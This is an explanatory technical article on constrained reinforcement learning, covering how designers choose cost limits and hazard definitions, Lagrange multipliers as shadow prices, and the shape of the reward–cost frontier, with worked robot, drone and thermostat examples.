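# How the behaviour of constrained agents depends on where designers set safety thresholds

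## Rewards, costs and the limit a designer sets

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events or the use of a restricted resource. It also adds a cost limit, which some authors call a threshold or budget, on how much cost the agent may accumulate. A person chooses this limit, usually before training starts, and the trained agent's behaviour depends partly on that choice.

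Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. At every step it reads its sensors and follows a rule, called its policy, to pick a speed and direction. It earns a reward of 1 for each parcel, and its total reward over a shift is its return. The lobby is full of chairs and plants, and the designer's software records a cost of 1 each time the robot brushes against one. Only two policies are worth considering in this example, and their numbers are invented. The short route through the lobby delivers 12 parcels a shift and causes 10 brushes on average. The long route round the back delivers 8 parcels and causes no brushes. A designer who counts only parcels gets the short route. If the designer allows an average of 5 brushes a shift, the best plan is to choose the route by coin toss before each shift, which averages 10 parcels and 5 brushes.

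The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with a reward to maximise and one or more costs that must stay under set limits. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the expected number of brushes, so individual shifts can exceed it. The coin-tossing robot meets a limit of 5, yet about half its shifts bring around ten brushes. A designer who needs every shift to stay under 5 has to set a different kind of limit.

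Most training methods fold the limit into the objective, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty on each unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. λ therefore rises while the policy's cost is above d, giving cost more weight, and falls towards zero while cost is below d, so that reward dominates again. At the solution, λ is also the shadow price of the limit, meaning the extra reward the best policy would gain if the designer relaxed the limit by one small unit.

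A limit binds when it reduces the best achievable reward. For the robot, any limit below 10 binds, and the best policy incurs all the cost the designer allows, because any unused brushes could have allowed more deliveries. A limit of 15 does not bind because the short route already complies, so λ settles at zero.

### What counts as unsafe, and how much of it

The robot's designer chose a hazard definition and a cost limit. The hazard definition is the rule in the cost function that determines what counts as unsafe, here any contact with an obstacle. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formally separates the two by defining a safe reinforcement learning problem as a constrained Markov decision process, which includes the cost function, plus a threshold.

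Changing either the cost function or the limit can change behaviour. Suppose half of the robot's ten brushes happen at crawling speed, and the designer decides to count only faster contacts. The short route now has a cost of 5, which meets the old limit, and the robot takes it every day. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 would have produced the same behaviour. However, the higher limit still counts every contact towards the ten, while the narrower definition allows any number of slow contacts, so further training may well produce a policy that shoves chairs aside all day at a crawl. The units also matter, since a cost of 2 per brush with a limit of 10 is the same problem as a cost of 1 with a limit of 5. A value of d therefore means very little unless one knows what the cost function counts.

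An example comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019 and that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe in detail. The environments supply the cost signals and leave the limit to the human designer. In the first constrained version of the "Goal" task a robot drives to a target while avoiding marked danger zones. A vase also stands in the scene, but hitting it costs nothing. In the harder version, hitting a vase does incur a cost. An agent that knocks over the vase in the first version can have a perfect safety record at any value of d. (The harder version also contains more danger zones, so a comparison of scores between the two would not isolate the effect of charging for vases.)

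### Limits against fixed penalties

Instead of setting a limit d, a designer could multiply the cost by a fixed, hand-chosen weight and subtract the result from the reward. Ray and colleagues proposed limits as the standard formulation largely because they thought this alternative inadequate. Their main objection is that there is no invertible map between a desired level of safety and the right penalty, or at least none that a designer could check before training. An agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. They add that a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure that the agent meets its safety requirements during training.

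The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving. If the designer instead sets a limit on the collision rate, the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that limit. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also warns that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

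The delivery robot shows that a fixed penalty can fail even when its weight is well chosen. With a penalty of w per brush, the short route scores 12 − 10w and the long route scores 8. If w is below 0.4, the robot takes the short route every day and brushes ten obstacles a shift. If w is above 0.4, it always takes the long route and delivers only 8 parcels. At exactly 0.4, the two routes and every mixture of them score the same, so nothing in the score favours the even mixture that the designer wanted. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that this is a general problem, because a task with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas a task with a limit may have only randomised solutions. Even a designer who knew the correct multiplier and used it as a fixed weight could therefore end up with a policy that breaks the limit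 or wastes reward.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the remaining time as possible at a third location between them. The agent can solve the problem by choosing among the available moves at random, with equal odds, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that it learns to do so. The usual remedy is to adjust the multiplier during training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that methods which do this do not in general settle on an optimal policy either. These methods can produce behaviour that meets the requirements over time, provided the multiplier keeps changing while the agent is in use.

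In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find a workable penalty in practice. They trained agents to reach a goal in a small arena and tried seven penalty weights for each unwanted behaviour, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

| Requirements on the agent | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
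| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| The same, and stay off lava 99% of the time | 49 | 2 met both and did well at the task |
| The same, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The collapse comes partly from searching a coarse grid in more dimensions and partly from the hazard definition. Looking at a marker barely interferes with reaching the goal, but the lava lies in the way, so counting contact with it as the hazard creates a much stronger conflict between safety and reward.

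A comparison outside reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier that adjusts itself, 15 reached that target. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that worked. Still, the result is fairly convincing evidence that the self-adjusting multiplier needs less precise tuning.

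Designers still normally choose penalty multipliers by trial and error. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes testing eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, to find the largest that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In one simulated driving task none of them did, so the experimenters used 0.3, which came closest.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because outsiders can check it and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, they argue, but can pass for routine tuning. This seems right, but it protects only one of the designer's two choices. A developer can also relax the requirement by keeping d fixed and raising the speed at which a contact counts without announcing it, which leaves the published limit unchanged.

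### Does safety stop improving at the limit?

Ray and colleagues give one more reason for preferring limits, and it is the most open to dispute. They write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a further fall in cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer", and that the cost limit marks this point. They make this remark without presenting data to support it.

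For some costs, reductions below the limit plainly have no value. Once a program fits in a phone's memory, making it smaller does not help it fit. This is much harder to believe of injuries and collisions, and bodies that regulate physical risk do not act as if it were true. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends limits on radiation exposure, states in *Dose limits* that limits alone do not ensure adequate protection. They work together with a separate principle of optimisation.

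Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), described such a scheme in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on major chemical hazards that it has since withdrawn. The guidance sorts risks into three bands. Operators must reduce risks in the top band, which are intolerable, almost regardless of expense. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the operator must adopt any further reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE assumes that following good practice is generally enough only for risks in the lowest band, which it calls "broadly acceptable". For risks to groups of people, the lower boundary of the middle band is about a hundred times below the upper one. The lower boundary is the closest equivalent to saturation, and the upper boundary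 corresponds to the limit.

In the terms used above, HSE combines a limit with a penalty on any risk below it, and the penalty grows as the risk nears the limit. An agent with only a limit has no incentive to reduce risk below that limit. Even if 4 brushes a shift are safer than 5, a robot with a limit of 5 will use all 5 whenever the extra one helps with deliveries. The agent's designer could add a penalty too, but would then have to choose one again.

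Ray and colleagues' own way of measuring safety is hard to reconcile with saturation. They score an agent's safety during training by counting all cost, including cost below the limit, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. If so, cost below the limit is as risky as the same amount above it. Ramirez and colleagues favour limits but accept a version of this objection. They say that a hard limit may impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants when a quantity should be discouraged but has no clear threshold.

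### Does a limit only move the problem?

The other main objection is that designers can define the hazard wrongly. They often write reward functions that fail to capture what they meant, and agents then earn high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Designers can make the same mistake with a cost function. Ray and colleagues themselves set out this objection, which holds that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around". The alignment problem is that of getting an agent to behave as its user intends.

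They reply that techniques that learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function equally well, so limits do not compete with that research. They also conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. When a robot switches to assembling a different product, the old reward is of little use, but the cost for striking a human is still relevant.

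The first part is sound, though it implies that the problem has moved. The second is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, since they wrote every cost function by hand. Neither part helps with choosing d, because a cost function learned from people still needs a limit. Roy and colleagues, who favour the approach, admit that thresholds can be hard to set by intuition, and mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent with no limit to find the typical range of costs. They suggest counting only whether a behaviour occurs at each step, so that the limit becomes a share of time, such as 1% of steps on lava. This makes d easy to interpret, but the designer still has to decide whether 1% is the right number.

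Ray and colleagues trained all their constrained agents at a single limit, d = 25, and found that the agents that kept to it earned less reward than unconstrained ones. Because they used only one limit, their results don't show how much reward and behaviour change when d changes. For the delivery robot, the effect of tightening the limit depends on where it starts. Tightening it from 15 to 12 changes nothing, but tightening it from 6 to 3 means the robot delivers 1.2 fewer parcels a shift and takes the short route on 30% of days instead of 60%.

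## How the best achievable reward depends on the limit

With only two routes to choose from, the delivery robot loses 0.4 parcels for every brush that the designer takes off the limit, wherever the limit stands between 0 and 10. Most tasks offer more ways of behaving, and the loss per unit of cost then depends on how strict the limit already is. A third route is enough to show this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot picks one of three routes on each trip:

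| Route | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 3 |
| Short | 12 | 7 |

The limit d now applies to the average cost per trip, and V(d) is the highest average reward that any policy can earn under that limit. No policy can meet a limit below 1, because even the long route has an average cost of 1. V(d) is 7 at d = 2, 10 at d = 3, 11 at d = 5, and 12 from d = 7 upwards. Up to d = 7, the graph of V is the return–cost frontier, the curve of the highest reward achievable at each level of cost.

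### Writing the problem as a linear programme

In larger problems V(d) is hard to find directly, because return is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities. For example, the chance that a robot is in a given corridor after 50 steps involves products of up to 50 of those probabilities. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by its occupation measure, μ(s, a), which is the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. If a robot spends 30% of its steps in the lobby and drives fast on two thirds of those, then μ(lobby, fast) is 0.2 and μ(lobby, slow) is 0.1.

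Average reward and average cost are then plain weighted sums. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, set out the resulting problem. With a single limit it is:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ μ(s, a) = Σ μ(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′) for every state s

μ(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ μ(s, a) = 1

Here r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s, and p(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The third line is a balance condition, which requires the share of steps the agent spends in a state to equal the share on which it arrives there. Every line is linear in μ, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total share of steps spent in s gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. In the lobby,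 the robot should drive fast with probability 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds.

The method assumes finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. The version for long-run averages also assumes that, under any fixed policy, the agent ends up circulating among the same states wherever it starts. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) uses a version for discounted problems, in which later steps count for less. In this version, the occupation measure gives more weight to early steps, and the balance condition has an extra term for the starting state.

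Zadorojniy and Shwartz also remark that the limits enter the programme only as constants on the right-hand side, which is equally true of the version above. Changing d therefore shifts only one boundary of the set of allowed occupation measures and leaves the rewards, costs and dynamics unchanged. Everything below about V(d) follows from this.

The three-route robot has a single state, the depot, so the balance condition holds automatically. The occupation measure is the share of trips on each route, so the robot maximises 4x + 10y + 12z subject to x + 3y + 7z ≤ d, where the shares x, y and z are at least zero and add up to 1. At d = 2, the solution splits the trips evenly between the long and middle routes, which gives a reward of 7.

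### The shape of the curve

Any policy that meets a limit also meets every higher one, so V never falls as d rises.

V is also concave, which means that each extra unit of allowed cost adds no more reward than the unit before it. To see why, take the best occupation measure for a limit of 1 and the best for a limit of 3, and average them. Because every condition in the programme is linear, the average satisfies all of them with a limit of 2, and its reward is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7. V(2) must therefore be at least 7. The same argument works for any two limits d₁ and d₂ and any weight θ between 0 and 1:

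V(θd₁ + (1 − θ)d₂) ≥ θV(d₁) + (1 − θ)V(d₂)

The argument for concavity assumes that the robot can mix routes. If it had to commit permanently to one route, its best achievable reward would be 10 at every limit from 3 up to just under 7 and would jump to 12 at 7, so the curve would be a step function rather than concave.

In a finite problem with one limit, V consists of straight pieces. Zadorojniy and Shwartz rely on a standard theorem that any policy's occupation measure is a weighted average of the occupation measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. Each is a point on a graph of reward against cost, and mixtures of these points fill a polygon. V follows the polygon's upper edge from the lowest achievable cost to the highest achievable reward. The robot's polygon is a triangle whose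 upper edge rises by 3 per unit of cost between d = 1 and d = 3 and by 0.5 per unit between d = 3 and d = 7, after which V is flat.

In a larger problem, the frontier can have too many corners, or kinks, to notice individually. With 20 states and 3 actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Most of them lie inside the polygon, but enough may lie on its edge to make the frontier look smooth.

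### The multiplier as a slope

The Lagrangian, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), connects the multiplier λ to the slope of V. For any λ of zero or more, the Lagrangian's maximum over policies is at least V(d), because the best policy within the limit has C(π) ≤ d and the second term can only add to its score. Strong duality is the stronger fact that, for the right λ, the maximum equals V(d) exactly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) derives strong duality from the concavity of V, on the condition that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. (For a finite linear programme it is enough that some policy meets the limit.)

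Take such a λ. No policy can then score above V(d) on the Lagrangian, so every policy π satisfies

R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ(C(π) − d)

Now apply this to the best policy under some other limit d′. Its reward is V(d′) and its cost is at most d′, so

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d)

*Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves the same inequality for problems with minimum requirements instead of maximum costs. On a graph, the inequality means the line of slope λ through the point (d, V(d)) never passes below the curve.

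Choosing d′ slightly above d and then slightly below it traps λ between two slopes. For a small step h:

(V(d + h) − V(d)) / h ≤ λ ≤ (V(d) − V(d − h)) / h

The left-hand side is the reward gained per unit when the designer relaxes the limit, and the right-hand side is the reward lost per unit when tightening it. Between kinks the two are equal, so λ must be the slope of the curve. At a kink they differ, and any λ between them satisfies the conditions for an optimum.

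When the best policy leaves some of the allowed cost unused, λ must be zero, because the policy's Lagrangian score is V(d) plus λ times the unused cost, and that score cannot exceed V(d).

| Limit d | Best reward V(d) | Possible values of λ | Gain per unit if relaxed | Loss per unit if tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
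| 7 | 12 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for d = 3 matters most in practice. There the shadow price is 0.5, but a correct solver could return a multiplier of 2. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (Gao, 2019) studies this situation in economics, where planners use multipliers to set electricity prices. It shows that at a kink any multiplier is an upper bound on the shadow price, and recommends using the smallest. In its example, a planner minimises a cost that rises by 2 per unit when x is above zero and by 1 per unit when x is below it, with a constraint that x cannot be negative. Every multiplier from 1 to 2 is valid. Letting x drop below zero lowers the cost by 1 per unit, and forcing it above zero raises the cost by 2 per unit.

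The kinks are also why a fixed penalty could only switch the two-route robot from one route to the other. With three routes, the robot takes the short one if the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.5, the middle one if it is between 0.5 and 3, and the long one if it is above 3. As a designer gradually raises the penalty, the average cost therefore drops from 7 to 3 when the penalty passes 0.5 and from 3 to 1 when it passes 3, and otherwise stays the same.

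In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) prove the general version for a network of sensors. A scheduler decides which sensor reports on which source, aiming to keep a remote controller from acting on wrong information while limiting how often the sensors transmit. The best penalised score is the lowest of finitely many linear functions of the multipliers, one for each deterministic policy, and the slope of each function is that policy's transmission frequency. In instances small enough to solve exactly, Sun and Pappas found the predicted plateaus, where a range of multipliers leads to the same frequency.

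### How large the multiplier can be

A designer who knows one safe policy can put a ceiling on λ without solving the whole problem. Suppose the safe policy earns R₀ and has a cost of d − δ, so that it stays below the limit by a margin δ. Inserting it into the inequality for policies gives R₀ ≤ V(d) − λδ, and therefore

λ ≤ (V(d) − R₀) / δ

The largest possible δ is the slack, which is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. For the robot, the long route has the lowest cost. At d = 2, the slack is 1 and the bound is (7 − 4) / 1 = 3, which equals the true multiplier. At d = 5, the slack is 4 and the bound is (11 − 4) / 4 = 1.75, well above the true value of 0.5.

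On the graph, the bound is the slope of a straight line from the safe policy's point to the point (d, V(d)). At d = 2 that line runs along the frontier, but at d = 5 it passes below the kink at 3, so its slope averages a steep stretch and a shallow one. A safe policy closer to the limit can give a better bound. At d = 5, using the middle route as the safe policy gives (11 − 10) / 2 = 0.5, which is exact.

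Singh and colleagues extend the bound to several limits at once, replacing V(d) − R₀ with the full range of possible rewards. From this they derive a ceiling on the reward a designer loses by tightening a limit. The ceiling is the size of the change times the reward range, divided by the slack that remains. If the robot's designer tightens the limit from 5 to 4, the remaining slack is 3 and the rewards range over 8, so the loss can be at most 8/3, or about 2.7. The true loss is 0.5, so the ceiling is crude, but calculating it requires only one safe policy and the range of rewards, both of which a designer may know before training.

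With the reward range in the numerator, the ceiling grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero, but the multiplier itself need not grow. As the robot's limit d falls from 3 towards 1, the slack shrinks to zero while λ stays at 3, because the frontier is straight there. λ loses its upper bound only at d = 1, where no slack is left and any value of 3 or more is valid. Below 1 the problem has no solution.

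Other problems do become steeper without end. Suppose a robot can choose any speed v from 0 to 1, earns a reward of v and incurs a cost of v². Then V(d) = √d for limits up to 1, and the multiplier is 1 / (2√d). It equals 5 at d = 0.01 and 50 at d = 0.0001. The bound, with a stationary robot as the safe policy, gives 10 and 100. A small slack thus permits a very high shadow price without guaranteeing one, and the designer has to look at the task to find out which case applies. (Small slack also makes learning harder: Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, show that the number of samples needed to meet a limit exactly grows with the inverse square of the slack.)

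### A drone and a building

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) reports how the best achievable performance and the multiplier change with the limit in two simulated control tasks. In the first, a supervisor program observes a drone's starting state and payload before each flight, then chooses one of six ready-made controllers to bring the drone to a height of 1 metre while random forces disturb it. Faster controllers track the target better but overshoot it more. The supervisor tries to minimise the tracking error (the loss), and the limit applies to the overshoot (the cost) averaged over flights.

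Each flight is a separate decision and there are only 600 starting conditions, so the best policy solves a finite linear programme of the kind described above. The supervisor minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, so the best achievable loss rises as the limit tightens. Always choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot gives an average overshoot of about 0.44 cm, and ignoring the limit gives about 2.0 cm, so only limits between these two values affect the outcome.

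| Limit on average overshoot | Best achievable loss | Multiplier λ | Multiplier converted to loss per cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 | about 0.006 |
| 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 | about 0.06 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 | about 0.3 |

The last column needs a conversion because Pandit and colleagues state the limits in centimetres but scale all costs to between 0 and 1 before computing λ. They list the slack at the 1.75 cm limit as 0.0667, which corresponds to 1.75 − 0.44 = 1.31 cm. One unit of scaled cost is therefore about 20 cm, so a multiplier of 6.04 means roughly 0.3 of loss per centimetre.

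The inequality for V(d′) confirms that the raw multipliers cannot be slopes per centimetre. For a loss, it implies that tightening the limit raises the best achievable loss by at least λ times the change in the limit. If 1.16 were a slope per centimetre, tightening from 1.75 cm to 0.5 cm would raise the loss by at least 1.45, but the loss cannot exceed 1 and actually rose by about 0.17. The converted multipliers are consistent with the losses, which rose by an average of 0.034 per centimetre between 2 cm and 1.75 cm and 0.134 per centimetre between 1.75 cm and 0.5 cm. Each average lies between the converted multipliers at the two ends of its interval, as it must on a curve that bends only one way.

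Over the whole range, the best achievable loss grew about two and a half times, while the multiplier grew 55-fold, a ratio that does not depend on the units. Reducing overshoot by a given amount therefore raises the loss much more when little overshoot remains. A designer who looked only at the multiplier near 2 cm would have expected a limit of 0.5 cm to raise the loss by less than 0.01, but it rose by 0.176.

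In the second task, the supervisor chooses one of eight thermostat schedules for a building each day, with energy use as the loss and discomfort as the cost. Pandit and colleagues measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside a comfortable range multiplied by the time spent there. Ignoring the limit gives about 34.9 kelvin-hours a day, and the lowest achievable figure is about 0.01. Tightening the limit from 30 to 2 raised the best achievable loss from 0.055 to 0.127 and the multiplier from 0.10 to 0.34. The multiplier had already reached 0.31 at a limit of 10.

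Both tasks end with a limit close to the lowest achievable cost, but the shadow price rises steeply in one and levels off in the other. This is good evidence that small slack alone does not predict a high price. The simple ceiling on λ would not have distinguished the tasks either. In scaled units the loss cannot exceed 1, so the ceiling is 1 divided by the slack. For the drone at 0.5 cm, that is about 350, while the true λ was 6.

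### Using a shadow price

A shadow price describes the curve only near one limit. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with the problem of minimising (x − 2)² when x can be at most 1. The minimum is 1 and the multiplier, which is the shadow price, is 2. Based on that multiplier, raising the bound on x by 0.01 should lower the minimum by about 0.02, and the exact figure is 0.0199. The same estimate for a full unit is a drop of 2, which is impossible because the minimum cannot fall below zero.

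Because V is concave, the multiplier can overstate the gain from relaxing a limit or understate the loss from tightening it, but it never errs in the opposite direction. At d = 5 the three-route robot has a multiplier of 0.5, which implies that tightening the limit to 1 would lose 2 units of reward, when it would actually lose 7. The error is more troublesome for a designer who wants to make a system safer, because a large tightening can lose more reward than the multiplier predicts.

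Units affect both the size of multipliers and how they compare. Lee points out that if the objective is in dollars and the limit is in kilowatts, the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains language-model agents to answer questions from a graph of linked facts, with separate limits on graph edges, interaction steps and tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes). It interprets each multiplier as the gain in accuracy from one more unit of that resource. The multiplier for tokens could easily be the smallest of the three because a token is a small unit, so ranking the multipliers would not identify the resource most worth expanding. To identify it, a designer would have to convert each multiplier into accuracy per dollar or per second.

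When limits overlap, their multipliers can be ambiguous. Sun and Pappas limit both the total number of transmissions and the number from each sensor. The choice of schedule depends only on the sum of the total limit's multiplier and each sensor's own multiplier. If the total limit equals the sum of the sensor limits, part of the value can move between the total limit's multiplier and the sensors' multipliers without changing the solution. The total limit may then have a positive multiplier even though relaxing it alone would not improve the result.

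Finally, the shadow price compares the best policy under the old limit with the best policy under the new one. Lee stresses that it does not predict how the old policy will perform after the change. If the designer raises the three-route robot's limit from 2 to 3 without retraining it, the robot splits its trips as before and earns no more reward, even though the shadow price is 3.

A multiplier taken from a training run can also be wrong because the trained policy may not be optimal. Suppose the robot never finds the middle route. It can then only mix the long and short routes, so its frontier is a straight line with a slope of 8/6, or about 1.3. Training would settle on a multiplier of about 1.3 at every limit between 1 and 7. That is less than half the true shadow price at d = 2 and more than twice the true shadow price at d = 5, and a designer could not detect the error from the multiplier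 alone.

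## How the best policy changes when the limit or its form changes

As the three-route robot's limit d rises, its best achievable reward V(d) rises without jumps. At a limit of 1, the robot takes the long route on every trip. As the limit rises towards 3, it replaces long trips with middle ones, and the middle route's share of trips is (d − 1)/2. At 3, it takes only the middle route. Between 3 and 7, it replaces middle trips with short ones, and the short route's share is (d − 3)/4. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.5 therefore switches a quarter of all trips from long to middle, while raising it from 5 to 5.5 switches an eighth from middle to short.

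These shares change gradually, but the robot's rule for a particular place can change abruptly. Suppose the long and short routes both begin in the lobby, where the robot turns left for the long route and right for the short one. The middle route leaves the depot by a side door. At a limit of 2.99, the best policy enters the lobby on 0.5% of trips and always turns left there. At 3.01, it enters the lobby on 0.25% of trips and always turns right. The best average reward rises only from 9.97 to 10.005. Averages over many trips would barely show the change, but an inspector who put the robot in the lobby at both limits would see it turn in opposite directions.

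Policies that behave differently can also tie for the best reward. If a fourth route had a reward of 11 and a cost of 5, the robot could meet a limit of 5 by always taking that route or by splitting its trips evenly between the middle and short routes. Both plans earn 11. Two robots trained at limits of 5 and 5.01 could therefore behave quite differently and earn almost the same.

### When a small adjustment is enough

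Zadorojniy and Shwartz worked out when a small change in the limit requires only a small change in the policy. They considered a policy that is optimal under a binding limit and changed its action probabilities without adding, in any state, an action that the policy never took there. They proved that the altered policy is optimal when the limit is set to the altered policy's expected cost.

At d = 5, the robot splits its trips evenly between the middle and short routes. By the theorem, every other mixture of those two routes is optimal for a limit equal to its average cost. A mixture with 25% short trips costs 4 and earns 10.5, so no policy with an average cost of 4 can earn more. The theorem does not apply if the robot starts from the even split and switches 1% of its trips from the middle route to the long one. That mixture costs 4.98 and earns 10.94, but the best reward at that cost is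 10.99.

The proof for ordinary "at most" limits works by substitution. The even split at d = 5 is the same as following the 25% mixture two thirds of the time and taking the short route for the remaining third. Suppose some other policy earned more than 10.5 at a cost of 4 or less. Using it in place of the 25% mixture would give a plan that costs at most 5 and earns more than 11, which is impossible because 11 is the best reward at that limit. The substitution needs the old policy to contain at least a small share of the new one, and it does whenever the old policy uses every action that the new one uses. (In a problem with many states, the shares are shares of occupation measures instead of trips.)

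With a multiplier of λ = 0.5, the short and middle routes both score 8.5 after the penalty (for the middle route, 10 − 0.5 × 3), while the long route scores 3.5. Any mixture of the short and middle routes therefore has the highest possible score, whatever the value of d.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, discounted totals and a fixed starting distribution. Zadorojniy and Shwartz add that the method works for fixed-length episodes, and for long-run averages if the agent keeps returning to the same states. If there are several limits, only the binding ones can change, and the new policy must still meet the others.

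Rewards, costs and dynamics must also stay the same, so the hazard definition cannot change. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, studied how the optimal value and policy respond to small changes in the immediate costs, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Such results matter for a controller that must estimate costs and transitions while it runs.

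### One probability to adjust

A standard result is that, with K limits, some optimal policy needs at most K randomisations. With one limit, this policy takes a fixed action in every state except one, where it mixes two actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz combine this result with their theorem to show that, between kinks, changing that one mixing probability is enough to keep the policy optimal as the limit changes. For the robot, the probability changes in proportion to d. In larger problems the change may not be proportional, because changing the choice in one state can change how often the agent returns there.

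At a kink, the mixing probability reaches 0 or 1 and the policy has to start using a new action, possibly in another state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the same structure to trace whole frontiers by moving between deterministic policies that differ in only one state. With 20 states and 3 actions in each, a deterministic policy has only 40 such neighbours.

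Adjusting a limit in this way requires an exact solution, because a designer with an approximately optimal neural network does not know which probability to change.

Estimating the costs from data adds further error. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) derives the size of the error in an estimate of the best achievable reward. Errors in the measured costs affect this estimate only when the limit binds, and then in proportion to the shadow price, which is the reward gained per unit of cost in the mixing state. The same measurement error therefore distorts the estimate more where the frontier is steep. The result excludes limits that some deterministic policy meets exactly, which for the robot are 1, 3 and 7.

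A designer can obtain every mixture along the frontier by moving the limit from 1 to 7. A fixed penalty, or a rule that commits the robot to one route, offers only the three pure routes. At a limit of 6.9, a committed robot still takes the middle route and leaves more than half of the allowed cost unused.

A robot can also fill these gaps without randomness by alternating between middle and short trips. This also gives an average cost of 5, and an observer can predict each trip. Iyer and Hemachandra (2010), in *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, studied how optimal randomised policies respond to the cost limit in discounted problems. They used the results to improve an algorithm for finding optimal policies that eventually settle into a fixed rule with no randomness.

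### Four kinds of limit

Up to this point the limit has applied to average cost. A designer could also limit how many trips exceed a given cost, how bad the worst trips are on average, or the cost of every single trip. The number 5 has a different effect in each case:

| Limit | Best mix of trips | Average reward | Average cost | Trips costing over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 5 | 50% middle, 50% short | 11 | 5 | 50% |
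| At most 10% of trips over 5 | 90% middle, 10% short | 10.2 | 3.4 | 10% |
| Worst 20% of trips average at most 5 | 90% middle, 10% short | 10.2 | 3.4 | 10% |
| No trip over 5 | 100% middle | 10 | 3 | 0% |

The second row uses a chance limit. The third row limits the tail using conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst trips. When 10% of trips are short, half of the worst 20% cost 7 and half cost 3, so they average exactly 5.

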